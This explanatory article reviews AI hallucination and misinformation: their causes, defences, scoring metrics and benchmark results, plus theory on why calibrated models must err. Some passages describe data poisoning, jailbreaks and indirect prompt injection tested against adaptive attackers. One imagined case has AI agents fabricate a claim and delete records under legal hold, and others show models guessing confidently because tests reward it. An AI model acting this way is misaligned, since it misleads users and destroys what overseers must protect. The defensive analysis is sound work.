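# Training data diversity, interpretability and adversarial safeguards against AI hallucination and misinformation

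## False outputs, their origins and the three proposed defences

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. They write fluently about almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Advice on the problem often recommends training models on more diverse data, making their workings readable to people (interpretability), and guarding them against deliberate attack (adversarial safeguards).

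*Misinformation* is false or misleading content in circulation, whatever the intent behind it. *Disinformation* is misinformation made or spread to deceive. Gomstyn and Jonker note in *AI misinformation*, an IBM guide for companies, that some definitions reserve "misinformation" for honest errors. The wider sense is easier to work with, since a false sentence reads the same whether its author lied or made a mistake. In *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, Hatem and colleagues propose replacing "hallucination", which they consider inaccurate and stigmatizing, with "AI misinformation". Their complaint is reasonable, but the replacement would merge hallucination with misinformation, and in practice each can occur without the other.

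A legal case shows the difference between hallucination and misinformation. IBM's Chrystal China (2023) recounts in *What are AI hallucinations?* that a US lawyer asked ChatGPT for case law in 2023 and received a list with case names, docket numbers and quotations. Several of the cases did not exist. The list was only a hallucination until it went into court filings, when it also became misinformation. Gomstyn and Jonker give the example of a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 US presidential election. The call was misinformation, and also disinformation, but it was not a hallucination because the software had produced what its operator wanted.

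### From training text to an answer

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large corpus of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. At each position i, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it, p(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) concludes that this objective rewards plausible continuations, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks confident.

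*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. According to China, good examples can teach a model to recognize when information is missing. Many developers add a stage in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. These ratings can do harm because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* lists this preference among the causes of hallucination.

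In *retrieval*, the system searches a collection of documents or the web at answer time and adds what it finds to the prompt, usually without showing it to the user. In Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania explains that this only adds context and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The answer can then use facts newer than the training data, but it can also repeat errors from the fetched pages.

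*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally, layer by layer, while it processes text, and anyone with access to the model can record them. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of research on models from data to deployment, describes a simple measurement that flags any neuron whose activation exceeds μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in its layer and the researcher sets k. A flagged neuron is unusually active for its layer, but this does not establish that the sentence being generated is false. Determining that requires labelled examples of true and false statements.

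### Four origins of a false output

Some false outputs occur because the fact was rare in the training data or absent from it. In an example from Lamba and colleagues, a model asked for the population of Atlantis may give a specific number. An early error can also lead to others as the model generates its answer. The simplest method always picks the most probable next token, and each pick depends on the text so far. If a biography starts with "doctor" where the person was a lawyer, the rest may describe a medical career. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* summarizes Kalai and Vempala's proof that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at some rate even if its training text contains no errors.

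Other falsehoods come from the training data. Web text contains outdated claims, jokes and propaganda, and Tech Policy Press' *How to manage misinformation in large language models* points to content farms and state-backed campaigns that try to shape what models learn. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, reviews studies in which models repeated familiar medical myths and added causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which makes the myths more believable. Some false text is planted deliberately. Nan cites research by Alber and colleagues in which this *data poisoning* led medical models to produce false diagnostic explanations.

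Even if a model's training data is perfect, its input can contain false text, such as a user's honest mistake, a wrong page that the retrieval system fetched, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a test with simulated patient cases that contained fabricated details. Models often elaborated on these details, and a prompt that warned against doing so reduced this but did not stop it.

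Finally, a user may ask for falsehoods, such as a fake news story or a script for a fraudulent call, and a more knowledgeable model may write better ones. Lamba and colleagues list ten causes of hallucination, with three in the data, three in training and four when the model answers. None of them covers this user. That omission is defensible in a survey of hallucination, but it means that remedies from that literature do not necessarily work against disinformation.

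The same false output can have more than one possible origin. Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary on the search page, once suggested adding nontoxic glue to pizza sauce, and China traces the answer to a Reddit joke from 2013. A better filter on retrieved pages would have stopped the joke if it reached the model as a search result, but not if the model had absorbed it in pretraining. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes *factuality* hallucinations, which contradict the facts, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. If the joke was in the supplied text, an answer copied from it would be faithful but factually wrong.

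When several AI systems work in sequence, a guess by one can become false text in the prompt of the next. China imagines a company in which one AI agent makes up the claim that a storage folder has had no reads in 90 days. The next agent receives the claim as verified input and recommends deletion, and a third deletes the only copy of records under legal hold.

### The recommendation in practical guidance

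Advice available to companies calls for diverse training data in almost identical words. An IBM article by China recommends "diverse, balanced, well-structured data", and another by Gomstyn and Jonker uses the same adjectives, as does the glossary of the software vendor Klu. Neither IBM article cites a study for the claim. The Communications of the ACM article argues that larger models trained on high-quality and more diverse data tend to be more accurate because they can take in more words in context. That argument concerns model size and gives no reason to think that more diverse data reduces false statements when model size and data quality are held constant.

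The sources are vaguer about interpretability. China mentions explainable AI under governance, which it says a clear division of responsibility makes possible, but describes no technique for it. Innodata's *Preventing Hallucinations in AI* argues that transparent decision-making makes errors easier to find and correct, then recommends a partnership with Innodata, which sells training data. Both pages list adversarial attacks among the causes of hallucination, but neither includes a defence against attackers in its list of remedies. Klu, by contrast, lists adversarial training directly after diverse data. *Generative AI in Medical Practice* comes closer to connecting the themes. Its discussion of model training covers hallucination, then the opacity of deep learning, then adversarial training, which it presents mainly as a way to check a model's integrity.

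So the "three-part recommendation" is really a cluster of separate tips. Each uses a word that covers several different engineering jobs.

### What "diversity" and "interpretability" can mean

A developer who sets out to diversify a corpus could do any of four things:

- **Variety of facts.** The corpus covers more people, places, events and subjects. This addresses gaps directly, but in a corpus of fixed size more facts means fewer repetitions of each, so the developer may swap missing facts for rare ones.
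- **Variety of wordings.** The corpus states the same fact in many different sentences. The hope is that the model learns the fact and not just one string of words.
- **Variety of sources.** The text comes from many independent publishers or points of view. Accurate accounts may then outnumber an error, though a wider intake also brings in more unreliable pages and more contradictions.
- **Variety of languages.** Facts that are common in English may be scarce in Arabic or Swahili text, and the model may answer differently depending on the language of the question.

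The proposed defences can conflict with each other and with other standard advice. Lamba and colleagues recommend deduplication, the removal of repeated passages, and report a result by Lee and colleagues in which it cut verbatim copying of training text from 1.926% to 0.189% of output. They also warn that it may remove useful repetitions, which could matter a good deal for facts that only a handful of pages mention. Diverse training data also has some benefits that don't make output more truthful. The survey cites research by Naous and colleagues in which models given Arabic prompts produced ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. These answers show a cultural skew worth fixing, but they are not false statements.

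"Interpretability" has two main senses. In the first, researchers try to understand how an ordinary model works after it has been trained. They may train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a claim is true, or they may switch off a component and see whether a false answer changes. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) called for more research of this kind, on the link between hallucination and the activation of hidden neurons. In the second sense, engineers design the model to be understandable from the start. For example, they may add a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that routes every prediction through named, human-readable concepts. Neurosymbolic systems, which Lamba and colleagues discuss, build logical rules or structured knowledge into training. Studying a trained model requires no change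 to its design but gives only a partial account that has to be validated, while designing for interpretability constrains the model before anyone knows how well it will perform.

*The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination* treats openness about training data as a foundational ethical principle. Such openness would help outsiders look for false or missing material in the data, but it would not show them how a model computed a particular answer.

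The entries below describe how each defence could work against each origin of false outputs. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

| Origin of the false output | More diverse training data | Interpretability | Adversarial safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact rare or absent in training | Add texts that state the fact, repeatedly and in different wordings | Read signs of a guess from the activations, then have the system abstain | No attacker to stop, though hostile test questions can reveal gaps |
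| Falsehood learned from the corpus | Add independent, accurate accounts that outweigh the error | Locate the learned association and suppress it, or compare it with outside evidence | Screen the corpus for planted text before training |
| False text in the prompt or a retrieved page | Fine-tune on varied examples of misleading context | Detect that the answer follows the supplied text against what the model learned in training | Filter and cross-check documents; keep instructions apart from retrieved text |
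| User who asks for falsehoods | No direct route: wider knowledge does not change the request | Detect internal signs of a deceptive task and block or alter the output | Train refusals, filter requests and outputs, test against attempts to evade both |

Learned falsehoods seem to be the hardest case for any method that relies on signs of uncertainty. Sebastian Farquhar co-developed a detector that asks a model the same question several times and compares the meanings of its answers. He told Communications of the ACM that the method does not catch errors a model makes consistently. A myth the model has learned thoroughly may produce this kind of error. Reading the model's activations might work better, or it might have the same limitation.

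### The evidence in the lifecycle survey

The survey by Lamba and colleagues covers all three defences, so it is the closest scholarly equivalent of the recommendation. The survey is selective. They narrowed 157 candidate articles to a core set of 30, dropping 58 because they could not get the full text. They class reading activations as detection, and data diversity, adversarial training and neurosymbolic design as prevention.

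The paper makes the strong claim that general diversity and coverage of data are "critical in avoiding hallucinations". In the same passage it warns, without a citation, that uncontrolled diversity, or variety that does not match the task, can introduce inconsistencies and errors and so reduce performance. This warning fits the paper's own list of causes, which includes conflicting training data as one of three data-related causes, because adding sources without checking them can easily introduce conflicts.

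The citations for the positive claim are a mixed lot:

- Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), judging by the title, deals with the use of language models and human intervention to generate varied text data while maintaining accuracy. The survey gives no hallucination result from it.
- Lin and colleagues (2024) get the credit for a framework that picks diverse hallucinations for people to label, but the title of the cited work describes it as a review.
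- Si and colleagues (2025) did measure outcomes. The survey reports a gain of 8.6 on FactScore, a measure of factual precision in long answers. The method in the title, however, is data *filtering*, which means choosing among examples and discarding some.
- Kandpal and colleagues (2022) supply the number in the survey's comparison table, a rise in question-answering accuracy from about 25% to 55%. The table describes the cost as "data scaling" and adds that scaling alone is insufficient.

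Two of the four therefore come with measurements, and none of the reported figures compares a more diverse corpus with a less diverse one of the same size and quality. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model can miss a question by declining to answer rather than by giving a false answer. Another reason to consult the original papers is that the survey elsewhere cites the same paper by Kandpal and colleagues for a finding about summarization datasets, although its title concerns "long-tail knowledge", the facts that few documents mention.

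The evidence for the other preventive measures is no stronger. The survey's table lists 89.3% accuracy under attack for adversarial training, but that figure comes from MNIST and CIFAR10, which are collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. The survey acknowledges that the robustness may not transfer fully to language. For neurosymbolic AI, the table reports that expert satisfaction rose from 47% to 70%, based partly on a mental-health application, and describes the evidence as mostly conceptual.

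Medical research gives a rough picture of which defences researchers have tried. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies from 2019 to April 2025 and sorts their strategies into seven groups. Retrieval was the most common, with 18 studies, followed by structured databases of medical knowledge, with 12. Seven studies used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Neither training data diversity nor interpretability has its own group, although some of the ten studies of specialized training may have varied their data.

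## Testing whether a defence reduces false statements

Lamba and colleagues give no matched comparison for data diversity, and many other claims about hallucination have the same gap. A fair test takes five steps:

1. Fix the questions and their accepted answers before any system runs. They should suit the kind of falsehood the defence is meant to prevent: obscure facts for gaps in training, popular myths for falsehoods the model has learned.
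2. Sort every answer as correct, wrong or abstained. An *abstention* is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".
3. Choose what to divide the wrong answers by. Different choices give very different "hallucination rates" for the same answers.
4. Run the same model without the defence, then with the cheaper remedies a developer could use instead.
5. If the defence should stop deliberate attacks, repeat the test against an attacker who knows how it works.

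Suppose two systems are given the same 1,000 questions. System A gets 700 right and 300 wrong. System B gets 680 right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 200. In the table, N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 70% | 68% |
| Errors per question | W / N | 30% | 12% |
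| Errors per attempted answer | W / (C + W) | 30% | 15% |
| Errors as a share of all responses that are not correct | W / (N − C) | 100% | 37.5% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | C − W | 400 | 560 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 per error | C − 3W | −200 | 320 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 per error | C − 9W | −2,000 | −400 |

A scores only two points higher on accuracy, which is about the sampling error for tests of this size. B gives fewer wrong answers, and that difference is far too large to be chance. If B differs from A only in declining 200 questions, then A answered 20 of those correctly and 180 falsely. A pharmacist shouldn't accept 180 false answers in exchange for 20 correct ones, though a quiz player might.

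### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer, because a guess has some chance of earning a point. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers who tune models for high scores will end up favouring guessing.

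The team checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The team concludes that adding more hallucination tests will not be enough while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

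Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which does not match its own formula.) Some university entrance exams in India penalize wrong answers in a similar way, as the American SAT once did.

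Stating the threshold matters because no model, unless it is always right, can be best under every hidden penalty. When the instructions include t, the same model can answer more questions at a low threshold and decline more at a high one. A tester can check this by running the questions at several thresholds and comparing the errors. At t = 0.9, for example, no more than about a tenth of the attempted answers should be wrong. The worked example is cruder because it applies different penalties to one fixed set of answers. At the highest penalty, both systems score below zero, the score of a system that declines every question.

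The argument is theoretical, and its three categories are coarse. They do not distinguish a slightly wrong date from a dangerous medical error, and there is no category for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn". Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, agree that right-or-wrong grading encourages fabrication. But in their proof that every model must hallucinate on some input, they define a hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer. Even "I don't know" would count as a hallucination, so the definition cannot be used to measure a defence that works through abstention.

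### What the main tests measure

The simplest tests use short questions with a single accepted answer. Rivus' *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* describes OpenAI's SimpleQA as 4,326 such questions, on topics from politics to video games. A language model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. One summary score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the fraction of all questions answered correctly, C/N, and the fraction of attempted questions answered correctly, C/(C + W). System A scores 70 and System B about 76. F1 still rewards guessing to some extent, because a guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, a threshold of only 38% for System B.

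*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when correct and incorrect answers are equal in number. Abstentions carry no penalty, so each error in effect carries a penalty of 1. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This figure is easy to misread, because a model that answered 99% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test in September 2026, at 1%. Any model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know.

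Accuracy on short questions is a poor guide to accuracy in a biography or a medical explanation, where one answer contains many claims. For these longer answers, a grader usually checks each claim, and the tester reports either the share of false claims or the share of answers with at least one error. The two figures can differ greatly. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking (the technical report published with the model), gives 0.8% for incorrect claims but 5.8% for responses with at least one major error. An answer with seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% risk of error, has about a 5.5% chance of containing a mistake.

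A system can reduce its errors per answer by writing less, so a tester should also report the number of correct claims. But shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026, its answers to health questions became about 12% shorter. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version had higher factual error rates than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures.

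Other tests check whether a model repeats a specific falsehood. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. A strength of this test is that it uses real failures. But earlier models' mistakes determined which conversations were included, so a new model may look better partly because it makes different mistakes. Checking for any error, as well as the reported one, partly protects against this. Outside organisations also audit chatbots with false claims from the news.

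A question can also contain a false premise, such as when a user asks why an event happened when it never did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected such premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a multilingual test in the same summary, Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of questions, the lowest share of any model compared, and unsure on 55.2%. These figures don't establish that the model is "well-calibrated", as the summary claims, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If all its other answers were correct, about 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

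These tests all tend to use a language model as grader, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that such a grader may accept a confident wrong answer. A grader can also reject true claims, which matters most when real errors are rare. Suppose 0.8% of a system's claims are false, and the grader catches all of them but also rejects 1% of the true claims. The measured error rate would be about 1.8%, with more than half of it due to the grader's mistakes. A sensible precaution is to have people check a random sample of grades without knowing which system wrote the answers. The questions may need the same check, because language models sometimes write those too. Artificial Analysis, for example, used a language-model agent to generate the 6,000 questions in the earlier version of AA-Omniscience.

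Tests also become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds that benchmarks meant to last for years are saturated within months. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience for version 1.1, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. A before-and-after comparison is therefore valid only if both tests use the same version. Leaked questions seem to be less of a problem for AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

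### Scores of current models

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1 at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

The published figures give approximate counts for two of these models. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to the remaining 37% or so. These two models are a real example of the contrast between Systems A and B, and a more extreme one. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Carbon would score about 45 points per hundred questions and Fable about 2.

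Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts. That is fair if reliability means knowing the answer, but Carbon fell short mostly because it did not fully answer questions, and it gave comparatively few false answers. The article's headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon has a lower hallucination rate.

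In April 2026 the best net score on the earlier version was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which shows how far accuracy and truthfulness can diverge. The newsletter writer Karo Zieminski pointed out its hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three figures for GPT-5.5 are consistent, because a model that answers 57% of questions correctly and 37% incorrectly gives a wrong answer in 86% of the cases where it doesn't give the right one.

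Developers' own reports are harder to use. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the flagged conversations, with the biggest improvements when the model spends little time reasoning. However, it presents the results only in a chart and cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Infobae adds that the October version of GPT-6 Luna still had lower error rates than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the update reversed only part of an earlier improvement.

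It is easy to read too much into relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and notes that the figure comes from an internal test set. Without the two underlying rates, a reader cannot tell whether one claim in ten or one in a thousand is still false. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives both rates for GPT-5 in August 2025: 9.6% of its claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The relative reduction is 26%, but the absolute reduction is 3.3 percentage points.

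All these results predate several current flagship models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists release dates of 9 November for Claude Fable 5.2 and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Web search and abstention training as baselines

To reduce false statements, a developer can give the model web search or train it to abstain. Neither requires a new training corpus or knowledge of the model's internal workings. A more elaborate defence is worth using only if it works better than both, or improves results when combined with them.

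Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Search may also do little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Mohsin and colleagues add that retrieval has its own weaknesses, since the model can take in only a limited amount of text and the ranking may favour the wrong passages.

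Search tools can also fail. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need search, but no working search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out more than ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

To measure what a defence contributes, a tester can run four versions of the system: the plain model, the model with the defence, the model with search, and the model with both. Suppose the defence alone reduces errors from 30% to 20%, while search reduces them to 8% with or without the defence. A product that already has search would then gain nothing from the defence, but a hospital system that cannot reach the web might still benefit. The tester should therefore say which setting the result applies to.

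Abstention training usually means fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it tends to get wrong, or rewarding it with a score that penalizes errors. It can appear to improve a model's knowledge when it has only changed the model's willingness to answer. Two recent Anthropic models show the opposite shift: on factual questions without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic reports more correct answers, more incorrect answers and a slightly lower net score, so comparing accuracy alone would suggest progress.

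The amount of reasoning at answer time can have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a higher effort setting often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Testers should therefore use the same setting for the defended system and its baseline. They may also need to measure at more than one point in training. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

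The fairest comparison holds the share of answered questions constant. System B answers 800 of the 1,000 questions, so the tester can rank System A's answers by confidence, withhold the 200 least certain and count the errors in the rest. If 15% of those are wrong, the same share as for B, a simple cut-off works as well as B's defence. If 22% are wrong, B either recognizes its own errors better or is more accurate to begin with. Repeating the comparison at several cut-offs gives a curve, which is more informative than one pair of numbers because a defence may help with easy questions and fail on hard ones.

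### Why a safeguard needs an adaptive attack

Unlike ordinary questions, attacks can be changed in response to a defence. If a filter blocks pages that contain a known false claim, an attacker can reword the claim until a version gets through. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. If a defence isn't tested against adaptive attacks, a high score may only mean that it stops earlier attacks.

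OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the difference, although they measure harmful assistance and harmful actions rather than false statements. One test uses a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier GPT models were bound to do badly on these prompts, because its attacker models wrote them specifically to defeat those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data. This guards against simple memorization, but the prompts still do not change in response to Astra's answers.

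A second test uses attackers that can. They probe the model over several turns, read its replies and change their approach. OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if it holds in all n. This is a much stricter standard than an average. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

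In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood an average of 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, and about an 88% chance in 1,000. A real attacker may do better, since each failure can reveal something about the defence.

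The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 injection attacks from its public competitions. An attacker allowed 15 tries at a scenario would succeed against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, and against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time. The attacks dated from early 2026, before Astra's release, so the 8.5% figure probably understates how often someone who had studied Astra could succeed.

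The same method works for false statements. The tester gives an attacker a description of the safeguard, a target falsehood and a fixed number of attempts to make the system state it, for instance by editing a page that the system will retrieve. Attackers should get the same number of attempts against the undefended model and the model with web search. The result is a success rate for each number of attempts. The tester then runs the original, harmless questions again with the safeguard on, because a safeguard can also prevent false statements by making the system refuse to answer.

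## Choosing how often each fact appears in the training data

A developer who can train on only a fixed amount of text can either cover more facts or state each fact more often. The choice affects how many false statements the model makes, even when every sentence in the text is true.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. New text of the same kind as the corpus will mention people and events that the corpus lacks, so a model that predicts such text well must give some probability to statements it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about what someone ate for lunch. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is helpful, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will usually describe lunches that never happened.

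### From generating statements to recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate by treating the model as a classifier. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains only valid statements. The trained model generates each statement x with probability q(x), so its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E. The argument then takes three steps:

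1. Construct a test in which half of the statements come from p and the other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from E.
2. Label a statement "valid" if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" if it is not.
3. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong labels. The letters stand for "Is It Valid?".

For any base model, meaning a model after pretraining and before any later training,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

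The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| and how often those statements occur under p.

The proof handles the two kinds of wrong label separately. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. The second kind is a valid statement below the threshold. The model must generate statements below the threshold as often as they occur under p, to within δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears here too, because valid statements have half the weight in the test that they have under p.

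Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whom the corpus never mentions. There are 365 possible answers, 364 of them wrong, and the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test. So err_iiv is 1/2, δ is 0 and the minimum error rate is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

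Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce its training loss, so training would normally have removed the mismatch. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also supports this with measurements showing that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, although it studied only one kind of calibration, based on repeated sampling.

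### Why facts seen once matter

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model these by choosing the correct answer to each question at random, independently of the others. The classifier therefore does no better than chance on facts missing from the corpus. This makes err_iiv at least about half the probability that a new statement concerns an unseen fact, and the factor of 2 in the bound cancels the half.

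Nobody can observe that probability directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the corpus. The estimate is the *singleton rate*, sr, which some papers call the monofact rate. It equals the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, N. The estimate works because a statement removed at random from the corpus is a good stand-in for the next one, and the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus is exactly the singleton rate.

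With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a base model satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because both the correct answer and "I don't know" count as valid. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate. It memorizes every answer in the corpus and guesses the others, so calibration alone doesn't require more errors than this.

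The table compares three corpora of 1,000 statements each.

| Corpus | Distinct facts | Facts seen once | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 500 facts twice each | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Second: 400 facts twice, 200 once | 600 | 200 | 20% |
| Third: 100 facts four times, 200 twice, 200 once | 500 | 200 | 20% |

The second corpus covers 100 more facts than the first, and the main term of its bound is 20%, compared with 0 for the first. Covering more facts can therefore make a model less reliable. But the third corpus has the same singleton rate as the second, even though it covers no more facts than the first. A developer can sometimes lower the rate without dropping any facts by spreading the repetitions more evenly.

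These percentages include only the main term. For 1,000 statements, the term with N in it is about 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a corpus this small. That term shrinks to about 12 percentage points for a million statements and half a point for a billion.

Deleting the 200 singletons also doesn't make a model more truthful. In the theory, a model with perfect memory answers questions about singletons correctly, and its errors fall on facts that the corpus lacks. The number of singletons only indicates how many such facts there are. If users ask about all 600 facts in the second corpus, a model trained on the first must guess or abstain on the 100 that are missing from its training data. The bound doesn't include those failures, because it applies only when questions come from the same distribution as the training text.

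Copying each singleton doesn't add the facts missing from the training data either. It lowers the measured singleton rate to zero, but the theorem requires independent samples, and deliberate copies aren't independent. If repetition reduces errors, it must do so another way, such as by helping a model with imperfect memory retain facts or by making the model less calibrated.

Narrowing what a model talks about also has limits. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract setting where a program learns to generate valid strings from examples. It proves that for some collections of languages, no amount of narrowing can bring the hallucination rate below a given level.

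### Limits of the theory

The theorem assumes error-free text and a single way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts have no pattern, but when there is one, it can help the model. Kalai and Vempala, whose earlier version of the theorem had no prompts, point out that a model has no statistical reason to hallucinate on arithmetic, because it can learn the rule.

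They also see no statistical reason for models to invent article titles, because most real titles appear several times on CVs, institutional pages and indexes. Models invent titles anyway, and limited capacity is one possible explanation. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory must give some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. It reports this overlap in confidence in small models trained on random strings, and in a language model fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real book numbers. A low singleton rate would not prevent such errors.

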